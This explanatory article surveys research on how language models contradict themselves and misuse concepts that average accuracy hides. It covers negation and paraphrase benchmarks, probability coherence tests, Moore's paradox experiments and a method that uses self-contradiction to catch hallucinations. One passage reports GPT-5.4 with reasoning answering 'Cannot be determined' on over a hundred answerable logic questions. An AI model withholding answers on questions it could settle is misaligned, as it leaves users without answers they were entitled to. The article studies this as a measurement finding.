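# Self-contradiction and concept misuse in language models: errors that average accuracy does not show

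## What are self-contradiction and concept misuse, and why count them separately from accuracy?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text after training on a very large body of human writing. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on such models. To test a model, researchers usually give it a fixed set of questions, compare its answers with an independently established answer key, and report the share it got right as a single number, called aggregate accuracy.

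Self-contradiction and concept misuse are two kinds of error that aggregate accuracy does not show. A self-contradiction is a pair of statements from the same model that cannot both be true. Suppose someone cooking for a guest with coeliac disease asks a chatbot whether ordinary soy sauce is gluten-free, and it says yes. Later she asks whether ordinary soy sauce contains gluten, and it says yes again. A grader with an answer key would mark the first answer wrong and the second right, because ordinary soy sauce contains wheat. The resulting score would not show that the chatbot had contradicted itself about whether the sauce was safe for her guest.

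Concept misuse occurs when a model defines or uses a concept correctly in one task but applies it wrongly in another. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model clearly and correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but supplied words that do not rhyme when asked to write in that scheme.

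Self-contradiction and concept misuse overlap, but they differ. If a model defines the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then writes a poem that doesn't follow it, it has misused the concept but not contradicted itself, because a poem is not a claim. A contradiction appears only if the model also presents the poem as ABAB and a reader adds the fact that the words don't rhyme.

Plain falsehood is a different kind of error because, as *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) points out, a false statement may be internally coherent. A model that calls soy sauce gluten-free, and answers every further question about soy sauce to match, is wrong but consistent. Consistency here means that a model's answers to related questions agree with each other, whether or not they are true.

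Truthfulness is the extent to which a model avoids asserting falsehoods, whatever its intentions. Unlike accuracy, it gives credit for declining to answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) accepted "No comment" as a truthful answer in *TruthfulQA*, an early test of truthfulness. A model that always gave this reply would, as they noted, be perfectly truthful, but it would score zero for accuracy against a key that expects answers.

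### Two models with the same score

A hypothetical test pairs each of 100 yes/no questions with its negation. For example, "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" is paired with "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" In every pair, one correct answer is yes and the other is no. Two models answer all 200 questions, and each gets 20 wrong.

One of them, the consistent model, makes all its errors on 10 pairs, where it gets both questions wrong. It answers no where it should answer yes and yes where it should answer no, so its two answers never contradict each other. The contradictory model makes its errors on 20 pairs, where it gets one question right and the other wrong by answering yes to both or no to both.

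| | Consistent model | Contradictory model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both answers right | 90 | 80 |
| Pairs with one answer wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Pairs with both answers wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong answers out of 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Self-contradictions | 0 | 20 |

In general, let N be the number of pairs, c the number with one wrong answer, and b the number with two. The model gives c + 2b wrong answers out of 2N, so its error rate is e = (c + 2b) / 2N. Its contradiction rate is c / N = 2e − 2b / N. At 90% accuracy, the contradiction rate can be anywhere from 0 to 20% of pairs, depending on how many pairs have two wrong answers. At 99% accuracy, it can still be anywhere from 0 to 2%.

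When a model contradicts itself, at least one of its statements is false, so a contradiction proves that the model has made an error even if nobody has an answer key. It does not show which statement is false. If one statement is the exact negation of the other, exactly one is false. Otherwise, both may be false. For example, a model might say that a vase comes from Athens and later that it comes from Corinth, when it comes from neither city.

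Agreement between two answers doesn't prove that they are correct. The contradictory model gives matching answers on 80 pairs and happens to be right on all of them. The consistent model gives matching answers on all 100 pairs and is wrong on 10. For a user who doesn't know which kind of model they are using, two matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem.

Real models mix the two patterns. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of 719 hypotheses from business journal articles was true or false. They counted an answer as right if it matched the original study's finding. In mid-2025, GPT-5 mini got 80% of the answers right. It was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses, wrong all ten times on 13.9%, and gave varying answers on the remaining 13.2%. Washington State University's press release about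 the study, *AI gets a D*, quotes Cicek on cases with five "true" answers and five "false" ones.

The study puts consistency at 86.8%, which is the always-right share plus the always-wrong share. That figure is correct for consistency but would be badly misleading as a measure of reliability, since it includes about 100 stable errors, meaning hypotheses that the model got wrong every time. An earlier run in 2024, with GPT-3.5, had 66.3% always right and the same 13.9% always wrong, so the rise in consistency between the two years came entirely from a larger always-right share.

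Cicek and colleagues concede that a published finding is not necessarily true, so all these figures may include correct answers that they marked wrong.

### Correcting for guesses

An accuracy of 80% on true/false questions sounds better than it is, because tossing a coin gets 50%. A chance-corrected score removes this head start by putting guessing at 0 and perfect performance at 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

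With two equally likely answers, chance is 0.5. If the error rate is e, the raw score is 1 − e, and the formula becomes

(1 − e − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = (0.5 − e) / 0.5 = 1 − 2e,

or one minus twice the error rate. An accuracy of 80% turns into 0.6, which is the "chance-adjusted" 60% that Cicek and colleagues report. It means that the model covered 60% of the distance from guessing to perfection. The phrase in the Washington State University release, "60% better than chance", suggests something else. Mancoridis and colleagues use the same scale upside down for tasks with two possible answers: they double the error rate, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing.

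The corrected score depends heavily on what counts as chance. GPT-5 mini was strongly biased towards answering "true" and was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original studies had failed to support. Its overall accuracy was still 80%, so at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%. Using that figure as the chance level instead of 50% lowers the corrected score from 0.6 to at most about one sixth.

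Pairing every question with its negation removes this difficulty. Half the correct answers are then yes, so a program that always answers yes scores exactly 50% and contradicts itself on every pair. But correcting for chance does not distinguish the consistent model from the contradictory one, because both have an error rate of 10% and therefore get a corrected score of 0.8.

### Where contradictions occur

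A model can contradict itself within one text, across repeated samples, between answers to related questions, or between what it writes and how it judges that writing. Each kind of contradiction needs its own check, and each check can give misleading results.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as words, sets strict criteria for contradictions within a single text. The grader must locate two passages about the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions, that cannot both be true. Both must still stand as claims at the end. In one example, a response identifies an artefact as a bronze *zun* but gives "bronze *ding*" as its final answer (the two are different types of ancient Chinese vessel). The requirement that both claims still stand excludes self-corrections. If a response first suggests *zun* but withdraws the suggestion because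 of the vessel's legs, that should not count as an error.

Chatbots usually choose each next piece of text with some randomness, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer, as it did with the business hypotheses.

Contradictions between answers to related questions are harder to score than they look, because identical answers can contradict each other. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) takes questions with open answers, negates them, and checks whether the model repeats its original answer. Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia, then names Canberra again when asked which city is *not* the capital. A script that rewarded matching answers would wrongly score this pair as consistent.

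The wording of a negated question can also make consistent answers look contradictory. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) asks each question in an affirmative and a negated form, and warns that "Is it not probable that…?" can sound like an invitation to agree. People often use the phrase that way, so a model that answers yes to both this question and "Is it probable?" may have meant the same thing each time.

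In the remaining case, writing against judging, a model produces something and then grades it in a separate query. In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, Claude set itself a question about two people at a family reunion, where the grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other person's mother. It answered that the two would be third cousins. When the researchers asked it to grade that answer, it disagreed. The answer was correct, since the two share a pair of great-great-grandparents, so the error was in the grading. The disagreement alone would not have shown whether the answer or the grading was wrong.

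### What follows for people who rely on a model

A user who asks a question once has the same 10% risk of getting a wrong answer from the consistent model as from the contradictory one. If she checks the contradictory model by rewording her questions, she will find conflicting answers on 20 of the 100 topics. She will know that something is wrong, but she will need an outside source to tell which answers to rely on. Checking the consistent model this way does harm, because the second answer repeats each of the 10 mistakes and makes her more confident in it.

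Engineers who study reliability already treat these properties as separate measurements. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists consistency over repeated runs, robustness to paraphrase and the match between confidence and correctness among the qualities that average accuracy does not capture. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) examined agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were generally more reliable than other models, but their gains in reliability lagged behind their gains in accuracy. Consistency often ran against model size. (Consistency in that work covers whole courses of action. Two runs that take different actions in a different order need not contradict each other, so the finding bears on self-contradiction only loosely.)

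The distinction also matters when a model reviews its own work. Self-review takes little effort, but it is useful only if the model checks by the same criterion it should have applied when writing. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it will. The study tested models on tax cases whose stated facts conflicted. The four most accurate models flagged 75–83% of the conflicts when asked to verify the input. When asked to calculate the tax, they declined to answer in only 0–15% of those cases, and largely calculated as though the conflicting statement were absent.

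General reluctance to abstain does not explain this, since the tested models abstained 27–92% of the time when a required fact was missing. The conflicts were in the tax cases, not in the models' own writing, so these are not self-contradictions. But whether a model acts on a conflict it can detect evidently depends on the task.

Developers often report how a model does on tests written for people, and readers take a high mark as a sign that the model can use the concepts tested. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this inference works for people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of orderly ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few questions will reveal the mistake. If a model's misunderstandings do not follow human patterns, a correct definition no longer implies correct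 use. The exam score still predicts how the model will do on similar exam questions, as Mancoridis and colleagues grant, but it may not predict how the model will do on the work people want it for.

### The truthfulness proposals of 2021

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed standards in *Truthful AI* for what AI systems may assert. They separated honesty (a system states only what it believes) from truthfulness (it states only what is true), and preferred truthfulness as the standard, partly because an evaluator can check it without first settling what a machine believes. Since no system can always be right, their standard forbids "negligent falsehoods", which are statements unacceptably likely to be false where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. They suggested rating a system by the average number of negligent falsehoods it states over some range of inputs,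 and also searching for its worst cases.

Neither their definitions nor their evaluation methods treat self-contradiction or concept misuse as a separate category. The standard covers self-contradiction indirectly, because a system that asserts a statement and its negation has asserted at least one falsehood, though perhaps not a negligent one. It can miss concept misuse entirely, because a poem that gets the ABAB rhyme scheme wrong states nothing false.

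Evans and colleagues come close in two passages. They say that evaluators should read each claim in the context of earlier claims, which could expose contradictions. They also describe truthfulness amplification, in which a user asks several follow-up questions and checks whether the answers agree with the first one. They say this requires the system's chances of error on the different questions to be at least somewhat independent. The consistent model does not meet this condition at all, because its errors come in matched pairs. A follow-up with the negated question would reassure the user every time, including the 10 times when both answers are wrong.

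*TruthfulQA*, published the same year, tested models on 817 questions in 38 categories, chosen to draw out popular misconceptions. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of them, against 94% for a human participant. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but uninformative answer about glass. Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models were better at imitating what people write, including superstitions. If so, falsehoods of this kind are good candidates for stable errors, because the training text favors the same false answer each time. The benchmark's main score cannot confirm this, because it uses only one answer per question and so does not measure agreement between answers. The researchers did sample several answers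 per question when choosing the questions, and dropped those that GPT-3 consistently got right.

Jacob Hilton's post *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* turned the same idea into a research target. Hilton, who co-wrote *TruthfulQA* and was then at OpenAI, argued that building truthful language models would be good practice for the harder problem of making artificial general intelligence act as people intend. He gave indicative numbers for the target: in ordinary use, 99.9% of the claims a model makes without hedging should be free of negligent falsehood, and 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should fail to get such a falsehood out of it within ten back-and-forth messages.

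The post does not single out self-contradiction or concept misuse either, though a tester allowed ten messages could well look for contradictions. A commenter worried that people would hear that a model gives honest answers 98% of the time, think the problem is 98% solved, and dismiss the rest. Hilton agreed that people might misread the results as more progress than they represent, and said that the value of the whole effort could depend on avoiding such mistakes.

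## How can a model answer nearly every question correctly and still contradict itself?

Accuracy scores each answer separately, but a contradiction involves two answers, so the share of pairs that contradict can be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. As the two hypothetical models showed, a model with accuracy a (at least one half) on both yes/no questions and their negations can contradict itself on anywhere from 0 to 2(1 − a) of the pairs.

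If errors on the two questions are independent, the model gets the first right and the second wrong with probability a(1 − a), and the reverse with the same probability. The contradiction rate is therefore 2a(1 − a). At 95% accuracy this is 9.5%, so independent errors alone make the model contradict itself almost as often as is possible at that accuracy, where the maximum is 10%. In general, the rate is 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between correctness on the two questions.

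The same reasoning applies to a question family, which is a question together with rewordings or logical transformations whose correct answers follow from its own. Each of the k answers implies an answer to the original question. These implied answers all agree only if the k answers are all right or all wrong. With accuracy a and independent errors, the probability of this is a^k + (1 − a)^k. For a = 0.95 and k = 5, this is 0.774 + 0.0000003, or about 77%. A model that gets 19 out of 20 questions right would then contradict itself in about 23% of its five-question families.

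| Accuracy on each version | All 2 answers agree | All 5 agree | All 10 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

In practice, a model's errors on different wordings of a question are rarely independent, because a hard question tends to be hard in every wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives each question its own success rate A, the probability that a model answers it correctly in a randomly chosen wording. For two independently chosen wordings of a yes/no question, the chance of a contradiction is 2A(1 − A). Averaged over all questions, this equals 2μ(1 − μ) − 2Var(A), where μ and Var(A) are the mean and variance of A. If A is 0.8 for every question, the model contradicts itself on 32% of pairs of wordings. If A is 1 for four fifths of the questions and 0 for the rest, average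 accuracy is still 80%, but the model never contradicts itself.

Faghih and colleagues use the same quantity to compare models. The chance that all k wordings succeed is the average of A^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is the average of 1 − (1 − A)^k. For k = 2, these always add up to 2μ, so if two models have the same average accuracy μ, a model that scores higher on one measure must score lower on the other. Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had average accuracies within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Llama 3 8B was 10 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed, but Llama 3.1 8B was 9.3 points ahead when one success was enough. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, different models came out ahead on the two measures about half the time.

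### Rewording questions by the rules of logic

Changing one logical feature of a question at a time helps show where a model contradicts itself. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) does this with a benchmark of 350 question families, each with one base question and four reformulations, for a total of 1,750 questions. The families fall into seven groups of 50: propositional logic, syllogisms, De Morgan's laws, quantifiers such as "all" and "some", multi-step inferences, nested negation, and conditional fallacies.

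One base question supplies the rule that if it is raining then the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Its four reformulations show the main transformations:

- The contrapositive turns the rule round: if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining. The answer is still yes.
- Double negation asks, "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" The answer is still yes.
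- Negation flipping asks, "Is the ground not wet?" The correct answer is now no.
- The passive voice asks, "Is the ground made wet?" This changes the surface of the sentence and leaves the logic alone, so it acts as a control.

Some families use two other transformations instead. One applies De Morgan's laws, by which "not both" becomes "at least one is not". The other rewrites quantifiers, for example by changing "not all" to "some are not". Models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". Gu and Chen ran the models in April 2026, with randomness switched off for every model that had that option.

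| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
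| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini answered almost every base question correctly, yet it got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families, with a margin of error of about 5 points. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model built for reasoning, had nearly the same base accuracy and got all five right in 96.9% of families.

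"Family consistency" is a slightly misleading name for this measure. Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if all five answers match the answer key, so five wrong answers that agreed with each other would count as inconsistent. This makes little difference for GPT-5.4-mini, because it got only 4 of the 350 base questions wrong.

### Contradictions or harder questions?

GPT-5.4-mini got 346 base questions right and 211 whole families right. In the other 135 families, or 38.6% of the total, it answered the base question correctly and then got at least one reformulation wrong. Nearly all of those wrong answers clash with the right one, so in that sense the entire gap consists of contradictions. ("Cannot be determined" is a complication, because it can be either a claim about the premises or a refusal to commit.)

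But the two figures come from different sets of questions. The 98.9% covers only the base questions, which are easier than most of the reformulations. The rates for each transformation imply that GPT-5.4-mini got about 90.5% of all 1,750 questions right. Five independent answers at that accuracy would all be right with probability 0.905^5, or about 61%, which is close to the observed 60.3%. So GPT-5.4-mini contradicts itself about as often as we would expect from its accuracy on the full set of questions if its errors were independent.

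If the reformulations had been as easy as the base questions and errors had been independent, a little over 94% of families would have been entirely correct. By this rough estimate, only 4 or 5 points of the 38.6-point gap come from asking five questions instead of one, and about 34 come from the reformulations being harder.

The contradictions are still real. If a model is right at rate a₁ on one version of a question and a₂ on another, it must contradict itself on at least |a₁ − a₂| of the pairs, however its errors are distributed. A model that gets almost every base question right but only 72% of contrapositives must therefore give conflicting answers on about a quarter of the pairs. But the split shows that the gap isn't evidence of an instability that no accuracy score could reveal, because accuracy over all 1,750 questions would have shown a problem that accuracy on the base questions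 did not.

### The objection from odd wording

Hardly anyone would ask a chatbot, "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" A skeptic could say that GPT-5.4-mini's failures show that it has trouble with contorted English, but show little about how well it understands mammals or rain.

The passive-voice control partly answers this. GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.7% on it, so rewording alone rarely caused errors. But passive sentences read normally, and a control as awkward as a double negation would be stronger. The contrapositive is better evidence because it was the hardest transformation for this model, even though "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" is normal English. Still, the contrapositive relies on the same facts as the base question but requires an extra step of inference.

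For two of the other models, the control does not support Gu and Chen's conclusion that logical changes cause the trouble and surface changes do not. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the passive voice than on contrapositives, double negations or negation flips. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 94.0% on the passive voice, within about a point of its scores on contrapositives and double negations. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, 25 of the 47 inconsistent families came from the nested-negation group, where the skeptic's case is strongest. Gu and Chen say that negation troubles language models much more than it troubles people, but they did not test any people.

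The skeptic can also point to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, which tested 29 models on questions about words like "probably" and "might". Accuracy on questions with the same meaning differed by up to 64 points depending on the wording of the negation, such as "incorrect" or "not correct". By the lower bound above, a 64-point gap means that at least 64% of the matched questions received conflicting answers. Some of those conflicts may arise because "Is it not…?" questions are ambiguous.

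Results on the same benchmark also point to a cause unrelated to odd phrasing. Most of the models favored one answer, "yes" or "no", regardless of the question, even when it contained no negation. The benchmark's score exposes this bias because it is the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose correct answer is yes and the other on questions whose correct answer is no. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance on that score. A model with this bias will contradict itself whenever a change of wording reverses the correct answer.

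Models fail in the same way on open questions in plainer language. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* checked that its negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous, then looked only at cases where a model had answered the original question correctly. Depending on the model, the answer changed under negation in 28.9% to 62.6% of these cases. In the rest, the model contradicted itself by repeating its original answer. When models changed their answer, the new one belonged to the right category 87.2% to 97.8% of the time, so they had evidently picked up what kind of thing the question was about. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that models react to a negation internally even where their output does not show it.

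The best reply to the skeptic comes from ordinary paraphrases, which involve no logical trick. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model reword questions from four benchmarks, two on facts and two on mathematics, and filtered out any rewording that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with the filter on 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked. The researchers then asked 13 models the questions, with randomness switched off. Most of the models were older or small.

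Average accuracy typically changed by 5 points or less, but results on individual questions changed much more. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on the original wordings, and also 16.9% when the researchers took its most common result across all wordings of each question. Yet the original and most common results differed on 23.1% of the questions, with gains on some exactly offsetting losses on others. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, was much more consistent on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy was about 94%, and its original and most common results differed on 3.1% of the problems. Its results still varied across wordings in 15% of the question families.

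On factual questions, those percentages slightly overstate contradiction because they count a change from an answer to a refusal, but they also understate it because two different wrong answers get the same grade. Random variation accounts for only part of the effect. In the same team's later experiments, two answers from Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed.

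Odd wording explains some failures on logical benchmarks, especially those with stacked negations, but it can't explain why ordinary rephrasing also turns right answers into wrong ones.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Turning it to high raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency from 60.3% to 85.4% and its score on contrapositives from 72.4% to 94.5%. With the setting off, prompting the model to think step by step raised family consistency only to 61.7%. This suggests that the benefit depends on how a model has learned to reason, and that users can't get it through prompting alone.

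GPT-5.4's family consistency was 86.6% (303 of 350 families) both with and without reasoning, but reasoning changed where the failures occurred. With reasoning, consistency rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation and from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies, but fell from 92% to 20% on quantifiers. Across the other groups combined, it rose from 85.7% to 97.7%.

The collapse came from excessive caution. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions. With reasoning, it gave that answer 119 times and was wrong every time, including on 24 of the 50 base questions. If "Cannot be determined" means that the premises leave the question open, the model contradicts itself when it answers "yes" to another version of the same question. If the phrase means that the model is declining to commit to an answer, the response is unhelpful but not contradictory.

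Gu and Chen's scores for individual transformations may not measure correctness. They give GPT-5.4 with reasoning 95.4% on double negation, but at most 89% of its answers can have been correct. It wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 38 of the 350 double-negation questions, counting only errors in the quantifier group. The 95.4% probably measures agreement with the base answer, so two mistaken uses of "Cannot be determined" count as consistent.

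Results on ordinary paraphrases are mixed too. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, long reasoning made the Qwen3 models more accurate and more consistent on average, though many answers still changed with the wording. The later study examined each benchmark separately and found that the effect depends on the subject. On grade-school mathematics, long reasoning raised the share of questions answered correctly under every wording by more than it raised accuracy, for all six sizes of Qwen3. On MMLU, that share fell by an average of 10.9 points, while accuracy fell by only 3. For Qwen3 8B, accuracy on the original wordings rose by 6.2 points, so its benchmark score alone would show an improvement, but the share of questions it answered correctly under every wording fell by 4.4 points.

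### Do the probabilities of "true" and "false" add up to one?

A yes/no answer doesn't show how confident a model is, so asking for probabilities gives a finer test. If a model gives a claim a probability of 60%, it should give the opposite claim 40%. Imel and Qi (2026) ran this test on three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*

Each model played a participant in a simulated exchange of opinions. It saw a claim, its own current probability for that claim, the probabilities reported by other participants, and in some cases evidence. It then had to return a new probability. A second, separate request described the same situation from the other side. If the first claim was that a token in a box is red, the second was that it is blue, in a box that could hold only one or the other. A starting probability of 0.25 for red became 0.75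 for blue, and Imel and Qi converted every other participant's number in the same way. The evidence stayed as it was. Writing q₀ and q₁ for the two answers, the discrepancy is

δ = q₀ + q₁ − 1,

which is 0 for a consistent model.

Qwen's two answers added up to 1.18 on average across 2,304 situations taken from a running simulation, and to 1.19 across 48 real claims that fact-checkers had already judged. The average understates the problem because sums above 1 cancel sums below it. On the real claims, the typical distance from 1 was 0.33. For the claims that fact-checkers had refuted, the average sum was 1.02, but the typical distance from 1 was still 0.29.

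Opposites of real claims are awkward to write, and some differed from the original in tense or modality. Imel and Qi therefore built 24 artificial cases with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a switch that is on or off, or one event coming before or after another. The descriptions of both outcomes are affirmative, so the model doesn't have to process a "not". As a control, they paraphrased each description without changing its meaning or numbers.

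In all three models, with and without evidence, switching to the opposite claim caused a discrepancy two to ten times as large as paraphrasing did. This is evidence against the idea that any rewording would have had the same effect. But the opposite request also changes every probability in the prompt, while the paraphrase changes none, so part of the discrepancy could come from how the models handle the numbers. Negation isn't the main cause. When Imel and Qi replaced "blue" with "not red", the discrepancy grew for Qwen and Llama but shrank for Gemma.

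In the artificial cases, the evidence was an audit record that the prompt described as free of error, which should have made the task trivial. A model given "the token is red" should have answered 1 for red and 0 for blue. Discrepancies did fall for Qwen and Llama, and about three quarters of their pairs (215 and 210 out of 288, respectively) were exactly consistent. Gemma's discrepancy rose. Qwen's discrepancy still averaged 0.17 over all pairs, which means that its inconsistent pairs had an average discrepancy of about two thirds.

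In the simulation, giving Qwen the original source text again lowered the average sum from 1.18 to 0.89. A fixed tendency to agree with whatever claim the prompt displays would have kept the sum above one, so that tendency can't be the whole explanation.

A simple repair is to average q₀ with 1 − q₁, since both estimate the same probability. The result is consistent by construction, and it lowers the squared error, averaged over the two wordings, by exactly δ²/4. That guarantee covers only a single step. When Imel and Qi fed the repaired answers back into the simulation for five rounds, the repair beat the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models. They also point out that a model that always answered 0.5 would pass the test perfectly.

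All three models are far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and the study gives no reason to expect equally large discrepancies in those larger models.

### Moore's paradox

Some statements clash even though they can both be true. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The two halves are compatible, because it can rain without the speaker believing it. The sentence has the form p ∧ ¬B(p), where B(p) means that the speaker believes p. But nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it, which the second half denies. A Moorean sentence is therefore not strictly a self-contradiction, and a test that looks only for incompatible statements would miss it.

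In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect what is wrong with such sentences. They took 200 everyday statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings: "but I don't believe that", the harmless "but that's okay", and the contradictory "but it isn't". Twelve models then judged whether a speaker called Robin made sense when sincerely saying each completed sentence. Eleven were open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the twelfth was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

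Taken together, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least, as people do. Reasoning made every model family accept Moorean sentences less often, but to different degrees. With reasoning on, Qwen and Haiku rejected them, while K2 and Gemma still accepted them about half the time.

The controls for wording are unusually good here. Paraphrasing the Moorean sentence, or inserting harmless material into the middle of it, did not make any model family accept it more often. Zheng and colleagues also kept the sentence the same and changed the situation. If Robin is reading "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it, she has asserted nothing about the gate, so what she says is no longer odd. This change raised acceptance of the Moorean sentence by 53 points with reasoning and 40 points without,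 compared with only 6 and 15 points for the harmless sentence. The models were evidently responding to how Robin was using the words, not just to a familiar string.

The inconsistency appeared when the researchers tested each model as both speaker and listener. As speaker, the model rated how likely Robin was to say each of several sentences in twelve situations. As listener, it was given the Moorean sentence and rated how likely Robin was to be in each of those situations. If the model relied on its speaker judgments when listening, it would consider only the situations in which it had rated Robin likely to say that sentence.

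Most models did not do this. Without reasoning, the model families considered 2% to 34% of the situations that their own judgments as speaker had ruled out. With reasoning, they considered 27% to 58%. They made the opposite mistake, rejecting the sentence in a situation where the same model would have Robin say it, 0% to 25% of the time without reasoning, and this rate changed by at most 11 points with reasoning.

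One of the twelve situations is like one in which a glass skywalk has passed its inspections but still frightens Robin, so she believes it is unsafe. As speakers, most of the models would have Robin say "It isn't safe" and not "It is safe, but I don't believe it is." As listeners, the same models accepted this as a situation in which she might have said the second sentence.

These rates describe how models interpret Robin, not how often they would utter a Moorean sentence of their own. The written reasoning may help explain the mismatch. In 70% of the reasoning traces for prompts without context, the model rejected the sentence by citing Moore's paradox or the rule that asserting implies believing. None of the traces included reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was in a position to assert. Zheng and colleagues caution, however, that a written trace may not reflect how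 a model reached its answer.

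## Can contradictions expose false statements when there is no answer key?

Gu and Chen knew the correct answer to every question they asked, so whenever a model contradicted itself, they could tell which answer was wrong. Most of what chatbots write has no answer key. If someone asks for a short biography of a little-known professor, nobody has a list of correct facts to check it against. But a program that got the model to contradict itself would find an error without knowing anything about the professor.

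Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, built such a program. ("Hallucination" is the usual word for false or unsupported content that a model makes up.)

### Asking for the same fact twice

A chatbot normally writes each sentence once, so there is nothing to compare it with. The program therefore has to get the model to write a second sentence about the same fact, without pushing it towards its earlier answer. Mündler and colleagues illustrate this with ChatGPT's description of William T. Freeman, a computer scientist at MIT. ChatGPT introduced him as a renowned researcher in artificial intelligence and computer vision, then wrote: "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States." The program handles that sentence in four steps.

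1. A small text-analysis model extracts a fact triple, consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. Here the subject is "He", the relation is "was born" and the object is the date.
2. ChatGPT gets Freeman's name, the text that came before the sentence, and the triple with its last element left blank. It has to write one sentence that fills the gap. It wrote: "He was born in 1960."
3. An analyser, which can be the same model or a different one, reads both sentences in context. It first explains whether they conflict and then concludes with yes or no. ChatGPT, acting as analyser, pointed out that the two birth years could not both be right.
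4. The analyser rewrites the original sentence without the disputed detail: "William T. Freeman was born in the United States."

According to Wikipedia, Freeman was born in 1957, so both dates were wrong. The analyser didn't need the correct date to detect the conflict. It also didn't correct the mistake, and the revised biography has no birth date. The program goes through the whole text three times in this way and then deletes any sentence that still produces a conflict.

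Mündler and colleagues got the most contradictions from ChatGPT when they gave it a triple with one element left blank, which produced contradictions for 17.7% of sentences. Having it write questions about a sentence and then answer them gave 10.3%. Asking it to continue the text from the same point gave 5.1%, since the new sentence was often about something else. Asking it to rephrase its own sentences gave only 0.2%, because a rephrasing keeps the original meaning.

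The explanation in the third step also helps. The analyser found 83.2% of the contradictions when it wrote an explanation before answering yes or no, and 65.4% when it had to answer straight away.

### What the contradictions revealed

Mündler and colleagues tested four models of that time, GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 13B, on 30 subjects taken from Wikipedia. Three of the researchers checked the sentence pairs by hand. The 17.7% for ChatGPT means that about one in six sentences had at least one triple that led to a contradiction. GPT-4 did slightly better at 15.7%, and Vicuna did worst at 22.9%.

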